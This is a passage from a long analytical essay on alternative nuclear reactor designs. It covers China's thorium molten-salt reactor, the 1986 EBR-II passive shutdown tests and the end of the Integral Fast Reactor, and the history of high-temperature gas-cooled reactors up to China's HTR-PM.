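China now leads the work. Its experimental reactor in Gansu province, TMSR-LF1, produces 2 MW of heat, a quarter of the Oak Ridge experiment's output. According to *大陸發展下一代核電 全球首座釷基熔鹽實驗堆 2035年前拚百MW示範發電* (2026), from the Taiwanese outlet 蕃新聞, China began the programme in 2011, and the reactor first sustained a chain reaction in October 2023 and reached full power in June 2024. Operators added thorium in October 2024, and in November 2025 the Chinese Academy of Sciences announced that some of it had turned into uranium. Oak Ridge never put thorium in its reactor, so this is new operating data, but Newsbeast's *Η Κίνα άνοιξε τον δρόμο και η Τουρκία μπαίνει στο παιχνίδι* cautions that earlier experiments had already proved thorium can become fuel.

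The Chinese team started from the American research, which was by then public. Its chief scientist, Xu Hongjie, compared the United States to Aesop's hare and China to the tortoise, according to Superinteressante. China still has much work to do. It plans to build a 10 MW research reactor next and a grid-connected demonstration plant of about 100 MW by around 2035.

American projects are also small. In 2024 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission gave Abilene Christian University in Texas permission to build a 1 MW research reactor with liquid fuel. The same year Kairos Power began building a 35 MW demonstration reactor at Oak Ridge, but that reactor will use salt to cool solid fuel, so it won't test the drain tank or the behaviour of fission products in circulating fuel.

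Materials remain a problem everywhere. The Chinese team has developed its own nickel alloy and reports much less corrosion, but only a larger plant can show whether the metal will last for decades. In October 2026 the reactor developer Thorizon and the Dutch research organization TNO started a programme to produce the corrosion data they need to qualify materials, according to World Nuclear News' *Thorizon, TNO launch MSR materials programme* (2026). Ramana would see the lack of such data after half a century as a sign that the problem is very hard, but it could equally be because hardly anyone paid for the tests.

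## The 1986 EBR-II shutdown tests and the end of the Integral Fast Reactor

Sodium breeders never reached the American market, but a small one, the Experimental Breeder Reactor II (EBR-II), ran in Idaho for thirty years. In two tests in 1986, its operators cut off cooling at full power without inserting the control rods. Both times the chain reaction died away and the fuel was not damaged. These results are some of the best experimental support for premise 2. In 1994 the government ended the Integral Fast Reactor programme, which had grown up around EBR-II.

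### Two tests in one day

Argonne National Laboratory's EBR-II was designed to produce 62.5 MW of heat, enough to generate about 20 MW of electricity. The core, the main pumps and a heat exchanger sat in a tank of about 340 cubic metres of liquid sodium. *Plant Inherent Control Testing in EBR-II* (Chang, Mohr and colleagues, 1987) gives the sodium's normal temperature as 371°C entering the core and 473°C leaving it. A separate sodium loop carried heat from the tank to the steam generators. The fuel was a uranium alloy in thin steel-clad pins, whereas most power reactors use ceramic uranium oxide.

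Argonne worked up to the 1986 tests gradually. *The Experimental Breeder Reactor II Inherent Shutdown and Heat Removal Tests* (Planchon, Singer and colleagues, 1985) describes a first group from June 1984. In the most severe of these, operators scrammed the reactor at full power and cut the electricity to all its coolant pumps. Natural circulation alone then carried the decay heat out of the core. The 1986 tests also simulated a failure of the control rods to insert, so the 1984 test was closer to the Fukushima accident, where the rods worked.

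On the morning of 3 April 1986, operators switched off the main pumps and the pump in the second loop, as a blackout would. The main pumps took about 95 seconds to coast to a stop. *Plentiful Energy* (Till and Chang, 2011) reports that the sodium leaving the core warmed by about 200°C in thirty seconds. That would take it to roughly 670°C, about 200 degrees below its boiling point of 881°C. Chang and colleagues put the temperature peak at about 90 seconds, after which temperatures dropped and fission power declined towards zero.

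The margin for the fuel was narrower. Planchon, Golden and colleagues had predicted that the hottest cladding might reach 802°C, allowing for uncertainties, which was above the normal limit of 715°C for such an event (*Results and Implications of the EBR-II Inherent Safety Demonstration Tests*, 1987). Argonne therefore used furnace tests of the fuel to work out a new limit that accounted for how long the fuel stayed hot. To check it, engineers ran one assembly hot in the reactor until its cladding leaked gas. In another full-power test, they extended the pumps' coastdown to 300 seconds, which lowered the predicted peak to 672°C.

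Operators restarted the reactor and ran the second test that afternoon. They stopped the flow in the secondary loop but left the main pumps running, so nearly all the heat stayed in the pool. The sodium entering the core warmed by about 40°C over about ten minutes. Warming the pool that much took only about as much heat as the reactor produced in four minutes at full power. Fission power fell almost to zero, and the sodium leaving the core cooled throughout the test.

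Till and Chang, who led the programme, write that the control and safety systems were disabled, but the technical paper by Planchon and colleagues reports that both tests kept some scram protection. For the morning test, engineers bypassed the scrams that respond to a loss of flow but installed a special one that would have acted if the core got too hot. In the afternoon test, the ordinary scrams stayed in service, and temperatures never rose enough to trigger them.

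Stored energy also helped in the blackout test. A small auxiliary pump ran on a battery, and engineers had changed the main pumps' controls so that spinning electrical machinery would keep them turning for longer. The full-power test with the auxiliary pump switched off used this slower, electronically controlled coastdown. The chain reaction stopped without control rods, but no full-power test combined an ordinary coastdown with a complete loss of pumping. Argonne called the result inherent safety, but in the IAEA's later terminology it is passive safety, because the hazard of overheating remained.

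### Why the power fell

Hotter sodium made the fuel and steel expand. The core became slightly larger and less dense, so more neutrons escaped and reactivity fell. Chang and colleagues describe slow changes of this kind with a simple balance. With a term added for outside interference, it is:

0 = (*P* − 1)*A* + (*P*/*F* − 1)*B* + *C*δ*T*ᵢₙ + δ*ρ*ₑₓₜ

- *P* is the reactor's power and *F* is the flow of sodium through the core, each as a fraction of its full value.
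- *A* is the change in reactivity, between zero and full power, that comes from the fuel being hotter than the sodium around it.
- *B* is the change that comes from the sodium warming up on its way through the core, at full power and full flow. This warming is proportional to *P*/*F*.
- *C* is the change for each degree that the incoming sodium warms, and δ*T*ᵢₙ is the number of degrees.
- δ*ρ*ₑₓₜ is reactivity from outside, for example from moving a control rod.

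The terms add up to zero because the power is steady. *A*, *B* and *C* were all negative in EBR-II. Engineers measure these quantities in dollars. One dollar of added reactivity is enough for the neutrons that fission releases instantly to sustain the chain reaction without the small delayed share that normally keeps changes slow enough to control.

In the afternoon test the main pumps kept running, so *F* was 1, and nobody moved a control rod, so δ*ρ*ₑₓₜ was zero. Setting the final power to zero gives δ*T*ᵢₙ = (*A* + *B*)/*C*. For EBR-II, *A* + *B* was about −0.275 dollars and *C* about −0.007 dollars per degree, so the reactor should have shut down once the incoming sodium had warmed by 39°C. Chang and colleagues report 45°C, and Till and Chang about 40°C. Because the reactor was producing hardly any power, the sodium left the core only slightly hotter than it entered, at a little over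 410°C, well below the normal outlet temperature.

In the morning test the flow fell while the large pool stayed at nearly the same temperature, so δ*T*ᵢₙ was close to zero. The balance then gives

*P*/*F* = (1 + *A*/*B*) / (1 + (*A*/*B*)*F*)

As the flow becomes very small, *P*/*F* approaches 1 + *A*/*B*. Power therefore falls with the flow, and the sodium's final temperature rise is its normal rise of 102°C multiplied by 1 + *A*/*B*. Chang and colleagues estimated *A*/*B* at between about 0.1 and 0.25. The last row of the table uses an invented value of 2 to show what happens when *A* is large.

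| Core | *A*/*B* | Final temperature rise through the core | Final outlet temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBR-II, low estimate | 0.1 | 112°C | 483°C |
| EBR-II, high estimate | 0.25 | 128°C | 499°C |
| Hypothetical core with large *A* | 2 | 306°C | 677°C |

The balance describes where temperatures settle, and not the peak on the way there. The peak depends heavily on how quickly the pumps stop.

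Oxide fuel has a large *A* because it conducts heat poorly. Till and Chang put its centre some 2,000°C above the sodium, compared with about 200°C for metal fuel. When power falls, oxide fuel cools a lot, its uranium-238 captures fewer neutrons, and reactivity goes back up. The sodium has to stay much hotter to offset this. In the hypothetical core, a loss of heat sink would also warm the incoming sodium by about 100°C instead of 40°C, if *B* and *C* were the same as in EBR-II. In Till and Chang's comparison of calculations for two large reactors that differ only in their fuel, sodium boils in the oxide core within about five minutes of a loss of flow without scram, but stays well below boiling in the metal core.

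The same feedback in oxide fuel is useful in a power surge because it slows the surge as the fuel heats. Cochran, Feiveson and von Hippel (2009) report in *Fast Reactor Development in the United States* that experiments at a small oxide-fuelled reactor in Arkansas confirmed this effect. Metal fuel is clearly better when cooling fails, but that doesn't make it better against every hazard.

Engineers can measure the relevant coefficients without staging an accident. Wade and Fujita (1989) found that passive shutdown works well when a few ratios between these coefficients satisfy simple conditions. At EBR-II, engineers had accurately predicted the full-power results from small changes in flow and inlet temperature. A future owner could use similar checks to see whether a reactor still had its intended protection.

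### What the tests left out

The EBR-II tests did not include a sudden insertion of reactivity. In the balance above, adding ten cents of reactivity with a control rod at full flow would raise power by 36 per cent if the inlet temperature stayed the same. Planchon and colleagues calculated that withdrawing a rod during a loss-of-flow test could overpower the natural feedback and overheat the core, so they disconnected the motors that could withdraw the rods but left the rods free to drop in. Argonne's solution for future reactors was to make enough new fuel inside the core to replace what burned, so the rods would never need to hold back much reactivity.

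Chernobyl was a reactivity accident of this general kind. Till and Chang misleadingly write that a "similar initiating event" had happened there and in Idaho. The Soviet reactor exploded after a power surge that its positive feedback made worse, and the EBR-II tests involved no such surge. A metal-fuelled, sodium-cooled reactor might still have avoided the accident, but the evidence for this has to come from its different physics, not from the two tests.

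The tests also relied on the pumps slowing down gradually. If all of them stopped abruptly and the rods failed too, Till and Chang expect some fuel to melt. They argue that the metal fuel would then disperse and end the chain reaction before most of the core was damaged, and that the tank would contain the effects. This is a weaker claim than the EBR-II result, because it is about limiting damage and the EBR-II tests caused none.

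The tests also provided little direct evidence about large reactors. A small core loses many neutrons through its surface, so expansion has a strong effect on it. Till and Chang calculate that the margin to boiling in a loss of flow shrinks from 170°C in a reactor with a heat output of 471 MW to 130°C in one of 3,500 MW. If the calculations are right, greater size reduces the protection but doesn't remove it. The calculations had predicted the EBR-II results well, but the 3,500 MW reactor would have had more than 50 times EBR-II's output.

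Finally, no sodium leaked in either test, so the tests did not show how the plant would handle a sodium fire or sodium reaching the water in the steam generators. Leaks into the water had helped to end sodium propulsion in submarines. A pool design keeps the radioactive sodium inside one tank, but the second loop still brings sodium close to water. The tests therefore showed an advantage over reactors that need a scram, but did not establish whether sodium plants are safer overall.

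### Rapsodie and the Fast Flux Test Facility

According to Lucoff's *Passive Safety Testing at the Fast Flux Test Facility* (1987), the first attempt to show that feedback and natural convection could protect a sodium-cooled core was a 1983 loss-of-flow test without scram at Rapsodie, a French experimental reactor. The EBR-II tests extended the approach to a power-producing plant and also covered loss of the heat sink.

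The Fast Flux Test Facility, in Washington State, was a better guide than EBR-II to how larger reactors and reactors with oxide fuel would behave. It produced 400 MW of heat at full power. In July 1986 its operators began a series of 13 loss-of-flow tests without scram, at up to half power. In the test that went from half power to natural circulation, the sodium leaving the hottest instrumented assembly peaked at about 510°C.

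These tests relied on nine gas expansion modules, which were pipes sealed at the top and open at the bottom. While the pumps ran, pressure pushed sodium up the pipes beside the core, where it reflected some neutrons back. When the pumps stopped, trapped gas pushed the sodium back down and more neutrons escaped. Lucoff inferred that the modules removed about 1.6 dollars of reactivity in the test from half power, more than five times *A* + *B* in EBR-II. He wrote that their effect overwhelmed that of the core's natural expansion, and wanted further tests without them. The results are good evidence that engineers can add passive protection to an oxide core, but weak evidence that a large core would shut down safely by expansion alone.

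### A reactor that recycled its own fuel

By 1986 EBR-II was the prototype for a larger project, the Integral Fast Reactor (IFR), which Charles Till's group at Argonne had proposed after the government gave up on the Clinch River breeder. Idaho National Laboratory writes in a history of the site that Till chose the name on his way to present the idea to Argonne's board. The name avoided the word "breeder" and drew attention to the plan to recycle fuel beside the reactor.

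The IFR depended on reviving metal fuel, which most developers had abandoned in the 1960s because it swelled and broke its cladding. Argonne left a gap inside each pin so that the fuel could expand before it pressed on the steel cladding. In some test fuel, nearly 20 per cent of the heavy atoms eventually fissioned without a pin failing. The safety advantage over oxide thus came from a fuel that the rest of the industry had dropped over a fixable fault. This is the sort of history premise 3 requires, although the rival here was another sodium reactor rather than a light-water reactor.

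The other half of the IFR was a process for recycling spent fuel. Operators behind heavy shielding would dissolve the metal fuel in molten salt and use an electric current to separate out fairly pure uranium and a mixture of uranium, plutonium and other heavy elements. They would cast these into new fuel and send most of the fission products to waste. Because the reactor could fission the heavy elements, Till and Chang expected the waste to remain dangerously radioactive for a few hundred years instead of hundreds of thousands.

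The April safety tests got little attention at first. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded later that month, a Wall Street Journal reporter wrote about the Idaho results, and Till and Chang credit his article with a sudden increase in support and money for the programme.

### The cancellation in 1994

The Clinton administration wanted to end research on advanced reactors, and its budget for the following year included no money for the IFR. The House of Representatives supported the cut. In the Senate, Bennett Johnston of Louisiana led the defence of the programme and John Kerry of Massachusetts led the opposition. After several hours of debate, the Senate voted to keep the programme, but a conference committee of the two chambers adopted the House's position. The programme ended on 30 September 1994, and EBR-II began shutting down.

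Cochran and colleagues argued against the IFR on cost. Its recycling process looked even more expensive than conventional reprocessing, and breeder reactors had looked more expensive to build than light-water reactors since the 1970s. Cheap uranium left little reason to pay the difference. The Department of Energy later used the process to treat leftover EBR-II fuel, and in 2006 it estimated that treating the remaining fuel would cost about $88,000 per kilogram. That figure is very high, but it includes waste disposal and covers 2.65 tonnes of unusual material, so it is a poor guide to costs at a commercial plant.

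Till and Chang reply that metal fuel is cheap to make, that recycling it takes only a few steps in compact equipment, and that long-lasting fuel needs recycling less often. These are reasonable grounds for expecting lower costs than the critics did. But nobody had built a commercial IFR, and developers of other reactors had made similar forecasts that proved badly wrong.

The proliferation dispute was partly about who might misuse the plant. Till and Chang argue that the process can't produce pure plutonium. Its product stays mixed with uranium and other elements and is so radioactive that people can handle it only by remote control. A bomb-maker would therefore need a further, unrelated process. This is a good answer to the fear of theft, but Cochran and colleagues were more concerned about a government that owned the plant. It would have tonnes of plutonium on site, along with shielded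 workshops and trained chemists who could finish the separation. Cochran and colleagues cite a 1992 study for the Departments of Energy and State that described several ways to get relatively pure plutonium with an IFR recycling plant. International inspection would matter more than the chemistry in stopping a determined government.

Safety seems to have played little part in the decision to cancel. Cochran and colleagues conclude that safety concerns contributed to the decline of American breeders generally, but that proliferation and poor economics mattered more. According to Idaho National Laboratory's account, opponents saw the IFR as one more dangerous plutonium breeder. Till and Chang blame opponents of nuclear power who had moved into senior posts. None of these accounts describes officials finding the IFR's accident risk worse than that of light-water reactors. The successful tests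 had no bearing on the objections that counted most in Washington.

Till and Chang believe that the programme would almost certainly have survived if it had lasted a few more weeks, until Republicans won control of Congress. They also write that another two years or so would have completed its main elements. The first claim is plausible, since earlier votes had been close and mostly followed party lines. The second looks optimistic, because the Idaho history describes a plan to burn IFR fuel in EBR-II for about two years, recycle it, and burn the new fuel for another two. Argonne had not yet recycled plutonium fuel at full scale, so it had demonstrated the reactor much more thoroughly than the system as a whole.

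This makes the IFR a mixed case for premise 3. Light water's lead hurt the IFR because a breeder had to compete with established plants running on cheap uranium. But the IFR's cost and the plutonium in its fuel cycle were also disadvantages, and American utilities were not ordering any new reactors in 1994.

### From the IFR to Natrium

Research on the recycling process continued under another name as part of the compromise with Congress. The George W. Bush administration revived fast reactors in 2006 as a way to destroy long-lived waste, and the Obama administration dropped the plan for early commercial use.

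The closest American successor is now Natrium, which TerraPower developed with GE Hitachi. It keeps the sodium pool and metal fuel but not the recycling plant beside the reactor. The first unit, at Kemmerer in Wyoming, should produce 345 MW of electricity, and molten salt will store heat so that output can rise to 500 MW for several hours. TerraPower began work on the non-nuclear parts of the site in June 2024, and Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff finished their safety review for a construction permit in December 2025. The company needs a separate licence to operate the plant, which in late 2026 was still years from producing electricity.

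The dominance of light-water reactors has already created a fuel problem for Natrium, which needs uranium enriched well beyond the level those reactors use. When the project began, only Russia sold such uranium commercially. After Russia invaded Ukraine, TerraPower gave up that source and in December 2022 announced a delay of at least two years.

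## High-temperature gas-cooled reactors: built, but not widely adopted

The high-temperature gas-cooled reactor got much closer to the market than the molten-salt reactor or the Integral Fast Reactor. American utilities ordered several large ones in the early 1970s, and the United States and West Germany each finished a plant of about 300 MW. Those plants and their smaller predecessors had all closed by 1990. The only one now operating commercially is a Chinese plant that has done so since December 2023. High-temperature gas-cooled reactors use a graphite moderator, like the older British and French gas-cooled reactors, but they are cooled by helium instead of carbon dioxide and use a very different fuel.

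### Coated particles

Each fuel particle starts as a tiny kernel of uranium oxide, which the manufacturer coats with four layers. *The pebble bed reactor at the Shidaowan nuclear power plant*, an article from the German reactor-safety organization GRS, lists them from the inside out as porous carbon, dense carbon, silicon carbide, and dense carbon again. The porous layer leaves room for the gases that fission produces, and the silicon carbide holds in pressure and most of the fission products. The finished particle, called TRISO, is about a millimetre across.

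In the pebble-bed version, each graphite ball is 60 millimetres wide and holds 10,000 to 20,000 of these particles. The balls move slowly down through the core, and a machine returns each one to the top until its fuel is spent. The other version packs the particles into fixed graphite blocks.

Helium doesn't react chemically with the fuel and can't boil. It leaves the Chinese reactor's core at 750°C, while the water in an LWR gets no hotter than about 330°C. The fuel particles can withstand much higher temperatures; according to Power Magazine's *Nuclear Milestone* (2024), the Chinese designers cite a proven limit of about 1,620°C for keeping fission products in. Strong negative feedback makes the chain reaction die away as the fuel heats up, so the main question in an accident is whether decay heat could push the fuel past that limit.

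### How a narrow core cools itself

At first, the graphite absorbs the decay heat. Each core of China's HTR-PM plant holds about 420,000 balls with a total mass of some 84 tonnes. If no heat escaped, the first hour of decay heat would warm them by only about 100°C. After that, heat has to travel from ball to ball by conduction and radiation, through the surrounding graphite and the steel vessel, to cooling panels in the cavity outside.

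For a tall cylinder that produces heat evenly, the steady temperature difference between centre and edge is

Δ*T* = *q* / (4π*k*)

where *q* is the heat produced per metre of height and *k* is the conductivity of the material. The radius doesn't appear. A wider core spreads the same heat through more material, but the heat also has further to go, and the two effects cancel. To keep the centre cool, a designer has to limit the power per metre of height, which leads to a core that is tall, slender and weak.

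The table applies this formula to four cores one day after shutdown, when decay heat is about 0.6 per cent of full power. It assumes a conductivity of 15 watts per metre per degree, a round figure for a hot pebble bed.

| Core | Full heat output | Height | Output per metre | Centre-to-edge difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVR, Germany | 46 MW | 2.8 m | 16 MW | about 520°C |
| HTR-PM, one module | 250 MW | 11 m | 23 MW | about 720°C |
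| THTR-300, Germany | 750 MW | 5.1 m | 147 MW | about 4,700°C |
| Typical large PWR | 3,000 MW | 3.7 m | 811 MW | about 26,000°C |

The last two differences mean that conduction can't remove the heat fast enough, so something else must; a core could not actually reach those temperatures. The calculation is crude, since it ignores heat leaving through the ends and heat that the graphite is still absorbing, but it shows how tight the limit is. If the edge of an HTR-PM core were at 700°C, the centre would be at about 1,420°C. Doubling the power in the same core would put the centre above 2,100°C, well above what the particles can withstand.

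*Featured article on Nature Communications* (Dong, 2025), written for the Tsinghua University institute that designed HTR-PM, gives about 200 MW of heat as the usual rating for a pebble-bed module. A taller core could produce more heat, but its vessel would be harder to make and its blowers would have to push helium through a deeper bed.

Matching the 3,000 MW heat output of a large PWR would take twelve 250 MW modules, though about ten would generate the same electricity because their hotter steam makes better use of the heat. Each module needs its own vessel, steam generator, blower and control rods. HTR-PM produces about 3.2 MW per cubic metre of core, roughly a thirtieth as much as a PWR. *“Advanced” Isn’t Always Better* (Lyman, 2021), a critical study for the Union of Concerned Scientists, says that, in general, enlarging a core without raising its power makes it easier to cool in an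 accident but can also raise its cost.

Experience can't remove this handicap, which comes from the way heat moves through graphite, but it might offset it. A country that builds ten modules instead of one large reactor gets ten times the practice, and HTR-PM's designers said in Power Magazine that costs should become competitive once mass supply chains exist. They estimate that the plant's electricity still costs about 20 per cent more than electricity from Chinese PWRs. Mass production could close a gap of that size, but light-water plants in the United States and France became more expensive as more were built, which is a reason for doubt.

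### Dragon, Peach Bottom and the cancelled orders

The approximate load factors below give each plant's output as a share of what it would have produced running continuously at full power from its first connection to the grid until closure. The figure for AVR is calculated from the European Nuclear Society's total of 1.7 billion kilowatt-hours.

| Plant | Output | Years of operation | Load factor | Reason for closure |
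|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dragon, Britain | 20 MW of heat | 1964–1975 | No generator | Partner countries stopped paying |
| Peach Bottom 1, Pennsylvania | 40 MW | 1967–1974 | 50% | Research complete; too small to be worth upgrading |
| AVR, West Germany | 15 MW | 1967–1988 | 60% | End of the test programme |
| Fort St. Vrain, Colorado | 330 MW | 1976–1989 | 15% | Breakdowns and repair costs |
| THTR-300, West Germany | about 300 MW | 1985–1989 | 30% | Technical faults, safety concerns and cost |
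| HTR-PM, China | about 200 MW | Since 2021 | Too early for a lifetime figure | Still operating |

Dragon was an international project at Winfrith in Dorset, where engineers did much of the early work on coated particles. It ran well as an experiment and closed because the partners couldn't agree on further funding. By then, Britain, the host, had chosen its heavy-water design for the next power stations.

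Some early faults were fixed quickly, as at Peach Bottom 1. The fuel particles in its first core had a single, poor coating, and the swelling fuel cracked 90 of the 804 fuel elements. The second core had better particles and lasted its full planned life.

General Atomic, the Californian company that had designed Peach Bottom 1, began selling much larger reactors in 1971. The biggest were to produce 1,160 MW, 29 times as much as Peach Bottom 1, which was then the only plant of its type generating electricity in the United States. Buyers of light-water reactors had made a smaller jump in 1968, when they ordered reactors four or five times the size of the largest one that had run for at least a year.

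The 1973 oil crisis then slowed the growth of electricity demand, and inflation and high interest rates made big plants harder to finance. Utilities postponed or cancelled their orders. General Atomic faced heavy losses on the terms it had offered, and its owners, Gulf Oil and Royal Dutch/Shell, preferred to pay to get out of the contracts. Within a couple of years the company had no large reactors left to build.

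Three of the six utilities involved kept their light-water projects through the same slump. Philadelphia Electric gave up two gas-cooled reactors at Fulton but finished two boiling water reactors at Limerick. Southern California Edison completed two PWRs at San Onofre, and Louisiana Power & Light completed one at Waterford. The utilities had ordered these light-water plants earlier, between 1967 and 1970, so by the mid-1970s the plants were further along and cancelling them would have wasted more money. American utilities also cancelled dozens of light-water reactors ordered in the early 1970s, so these three utilities' choices don't directly show which design they thought was better.

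Because General Atomic entered the market late, its reactors were last in line when money ran short, and the company had no other large orders to sustain it. General Electric had also lost money on its early turnkey plants, but it went on to sell dozens more.

### Fort St. Vrain and THTR-300

The cancelled reactors might not have worked. General Atomic's intermediate plant, Fort St. Vrain, first supplied electricity in December 1976, after the large orders had collapsed. Its helium blowers had water-lubricated bearings, and the water repeatedly leaked into the reactor. It corroded metal parts and kept the plant shut for long periods while operators dried out the reactor. During an emergency shutdown in June 1984, six of the reactor's 37 pairs of control rods failed to drop. The utility closed the plant in 1989 after finding cracks in the steam generators.

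The fuel performed well throughout. Most of the trouble came from the bearings, which HTR-PM avoids by using magnetic bearings that need no lubricant. The bearing problem was a first-of-a-kind fault that a second plant could have fixed, but none was built because the customers had already left.

THTR-300 took about fourteen years to build. Its shutdown rods pushed directly into the pebble bed and broke far more pebbles than the designers had expected. In May 1986, days after the Chernobyl accident, the plant released a small amount of radioactive dust while operators were clearing a jam in the fuel-feeding system, and it lost much of its local support in the public row that followed. Inspectors later found broken bolts in the hot-gas ducts. The operator and the two governments involved couldn't agree on who should bear the future costs, and the plant shut permanently in September 1989. It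 had accumulated 423 days of full-load operation, by GRS's count.

Later pebble-bed designs put the control rods in the graphite around the bed, so the problem of broken balls could also be fixed. The public hostility was partly due to timing. Established light-water plants in West Germany faced the same anger after Chernobyl, but they were earning money and their owners had good reason to defend them.

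Neither plant could remove decay heat passively, which is the safety feature that now attracts people to the design. Both had wide, powerful cores that relied on powered blowers to remove this heat, as the table of temperatures shows for THTR-300. The reactors on General Atomic's order book also lacked the feature. *The High Temperature Gas-cooled Reactor* (Kugeler, Nabielek and Buckthorpe, 2017) reports that designers turned to modules of 200 to 600 MW of heat with inherent heat removal only after the Three Mile Island accident. Premise 2 therefore needs a date for this family, because light-water reactors already dominated the market by the time engineers had designed the passively cooled version.

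### What happened inside the AVR

The AVR, a small reactor at Jülich, was the exception. Its power was low enough for the core to cool itself. Its operators demonstrated this in 1970, sixteen years before the similar tests at EBR-II, by stopping the helium blowers at full power and blocking the shutdown rods. The chain reaction died away as the core warmed up.

In 1988 the AVR's operators went further and simulated a complete loss of helium. Letting the gas out took so long that most of the real decay heat would have gone by then, so they used a little fission power to imitate it. *Preparation, conduct, and experimental results of the AVR loss-of-coolant accident simulation test* reports that the reactor responded safely, and that nobody had deliberately put any other nuclear power plant through such conditions without emergency cooling.

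By then the AVR's operators had also learned that they didn't know how hot their core was. Fixed thermometers don't survive in a bed of moving balls, so in 1970 and 1972 the operators had measured temperatures by sending graphite balls containing wires with known melting points through the core. In 1974 they raised the average temperature of the outgoing helium from 850°C to 950°C, but they didn't repeat the measurement until 1986. About 15 per cent of the 143 test balls they examined then had been hotter than 1,280°C, the highest temperature the wires could register. The original design limit for the surface of a fuel ball was 1,070°C.

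These figures come from Küppers, Hahn and colleagues (2014), in *Der Versuchsreaktor AVR*, an outside review that the Jülich research centre and the reactor's owner commissioned after Fukushima. The reviewers couldn't understand the fourteen-year gap, especially since internal notes from 1977 already mentioned excessive temperatures. They found several probable causes, none of which could explain the temperatures by itself. These included helium that bypassed the core, errors in distributing fresh fuel, and uncertainty about how the balls moved and packed together.

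The helium circuit was also badly contaminated. In *A safety re-evaluation of the AVR pebble bed reactor operation* (2008), Rainer Moormann, a scientist at Jülich, estimated that several per cent of a core's worth of metallic fission products, such as strontium-90 and caesium-137, had escaped from the fuel and settled in the circuit. This was orders of magnitude more than originally predicted. Much of it clung to graphite dust, some of which would blow out if a pipe broke.

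Defenders of the pebble bed blame the AVR's early fuel, which was much worse than modern TRISO particles. Moormann mainly blames the heat. Metals slowly diffuse through even intact coatings if the particles stay hot enough for long enough, whereas the metal cladding in an LWR stays below 600°C and blocks them completely. The evidence from the AVR can't fully separate the two explanations, because the operators loaded a fuel type with many defective particles at the end of 1973 and raised the helium temperature two months later. Küppers and colleagues consider the cause unproven but think heat was probably responsible, at least in combination with the early fuel.

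That puts them closer to Moormann on the AVR's past, but it doesn't settle how modern fuel would perform. In laboratory tests, modern particles retained fission products very well up to 1,600°C under the conditions designers expect. Moormann himself estimates that such fuel would have cut the AVR's strontium contamination by a factor of 10 to 30, with smaller reductions for caesium. But he concluded that future 400 MW reactors, which would run at high temperatures for decades, would need a gas-tight containment building even if their cores stayed as cool as predicted.

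In May 1978, a leak in the steam generator directly above the AVR's core let in about 27 cubic metres of water, exposing a different weakness. Water is a moderator, so a limited amount can raise the reactivity of a graphite core, and steam reacts with hot graphite to form flammable gas. Neither danger materialized. But the staff thought the moisture came from a minor leak of a kind they had dried out before. They adjusted the moisture instruments to prevent an automatic shutdown and ran the reactor for six days before finding the cause.

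The authorities put the event in the lowest reporting category. Küppers and colleagues think it belonged at least one category higher and possibly in the highest. They suggest that the operator generally reported so little because its staff were convinced the reactor was inherently safe. If so, a real safety advantage had made people less careful. Strontium, probably from this accident, turned up in the groundwater about twenty years later, but the reviewers found no sign that it had given anyone a significant dose.

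Better fuel and placing the steam generator lower deal with two of the AVR's problems. A third, the difficulty of measuring temperatures inside a moving bed, is inherent to the pebble-bed design but does not affect reactors with fixed graphite blocks. Germany's withdrawal made it harder to learn from these problems. According to Nuclear Engineering International's summary of the Jülich safety studies, research shrank from 1989 and nobody adequately evaluated the experience from the two German plants.

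### China's HTR-PM

HTR-PM is based on a modular German design from the 1980s that was never built. Chinese engineers ran a 10 MW test reactor near Beijing, then spent about eleven years building the full-sized plant at Shidao Bay in Shandong province. The plant's two reactors drive one turbine. The steam generators stand in separate vessels, lower than the cores, so leaking water is less likely to reach the fuel.

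The designers tested one reactor on 23 August 2023 and the other on 1 September. Each was producing 200 MW of heat when operators cut the power supply. The helium blowers and feedwater pumps stopped, valves isolated the steam generator, and the reactor went into emergency shutdown. The core then had no powered cooling. Temperatures stabilized within about a day and a half, according to Dalton (2024) in *Critical Cooling Test On Shidao Bay-1 Nuclear Plant A Success, Says Researchers*. Earlier demonstrations had used reactors of no more than about 45 MW, according to The Chemical Engineer's *Chinese nuclear reactor completes world-first passive cooling test*.

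These tests are strong evidence that a commercial-sized core can survive the loss of power that destroyed three reactors at Fukushima, but they covered less than some of the publicity suggests. GRS rates each module at 250 MW, so the tests began at four-fifths of that power. The helium also stayed in the reactor under pressure, where it could still carry some heat by natural circulation, although Dong calls them loss-of-coolant tests. The evidence that the core would survive a real loss of helium comes from calculations and the AVR's simulation. The calculations are credible, but a measurement would be better, given the AVR's unexpected temperatures.

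The Chinese tests also used the shutdown rods, but JAEA, Japan's atomic energy agency, has tested a smaller reactor without them. On 27 March 2024, it stopped all the helium blowers while the 30 MW test reactor was running at full power, and the power fell to about zero by itself.

GRS follows the IAEA's advice and doesn't call HTR-PM as a whole inherently safe. It points out that air or water could still enter the reactor and corrode the graphite. HTR-PM also has no pressure-tight containment. If a pipe broke, the first burst of helium would leave the building through filters, carrying whatever fission products had escaped from the fuel particles. GRS expects the amount to be small. Moormann argues that it depends on how much has built up in the circuit over years of operation, so a two-day test can't show whether the amount would be small. HTR-PM's helium is 200 degrees cooler than the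 AVR's was at its hottest setting, which should help a great deal. Moormann proposed lower temperatures as one remedy.

By late 2026 the plant had been in commercial service for less than three years. Dong reports that it handled power changes, a turbine trip, and the scram of one reactor while the other kept running. These results matter for any plant that connects many modules to one turbine, but a buyer would also want to see several years of high output.

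China is going ahead anyway. In August 2024 the government approved a station at Xuwei, in Jiangsu province, that will combine two PWRs with a six-module pebble-bed unit and sell steam to a petrochemical complex. In the United States, X-energy plans four pebble-bed modules totaling 320 MW at a Dow chemical site in Texas. These modules need the same more highly enriched uranium that delayed Natrium. Both projects would serve customers who want steam hotter than an LWR can produce by itself. In that market the gas-cooled reactor competes mainly with coal and gas boilers, so the LWR's long lead in electricity generation matters much less.

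## The inherently safe reactor movement of the 1980s and the passive light-water reactor

In March 1979 a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island Unit 2, a PWR in Pennsylvania that had entered commercial service three months earlier, and cooling water escaped. The operators misread their instruments, decided that the reactor had too much water, and cut back the emergency pumps. About half of the core melted, but very little radioactivity got out.

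American regulators and utilities responded by adding safeguards. Some engineers wanted to replace the design instead, and the Chernobyl accident seven years later gave them a much larger audience. American and European utilities bought none of the reactors these engineers proposed, but the light-water industry adopted part of their idea.

### A market without buyers

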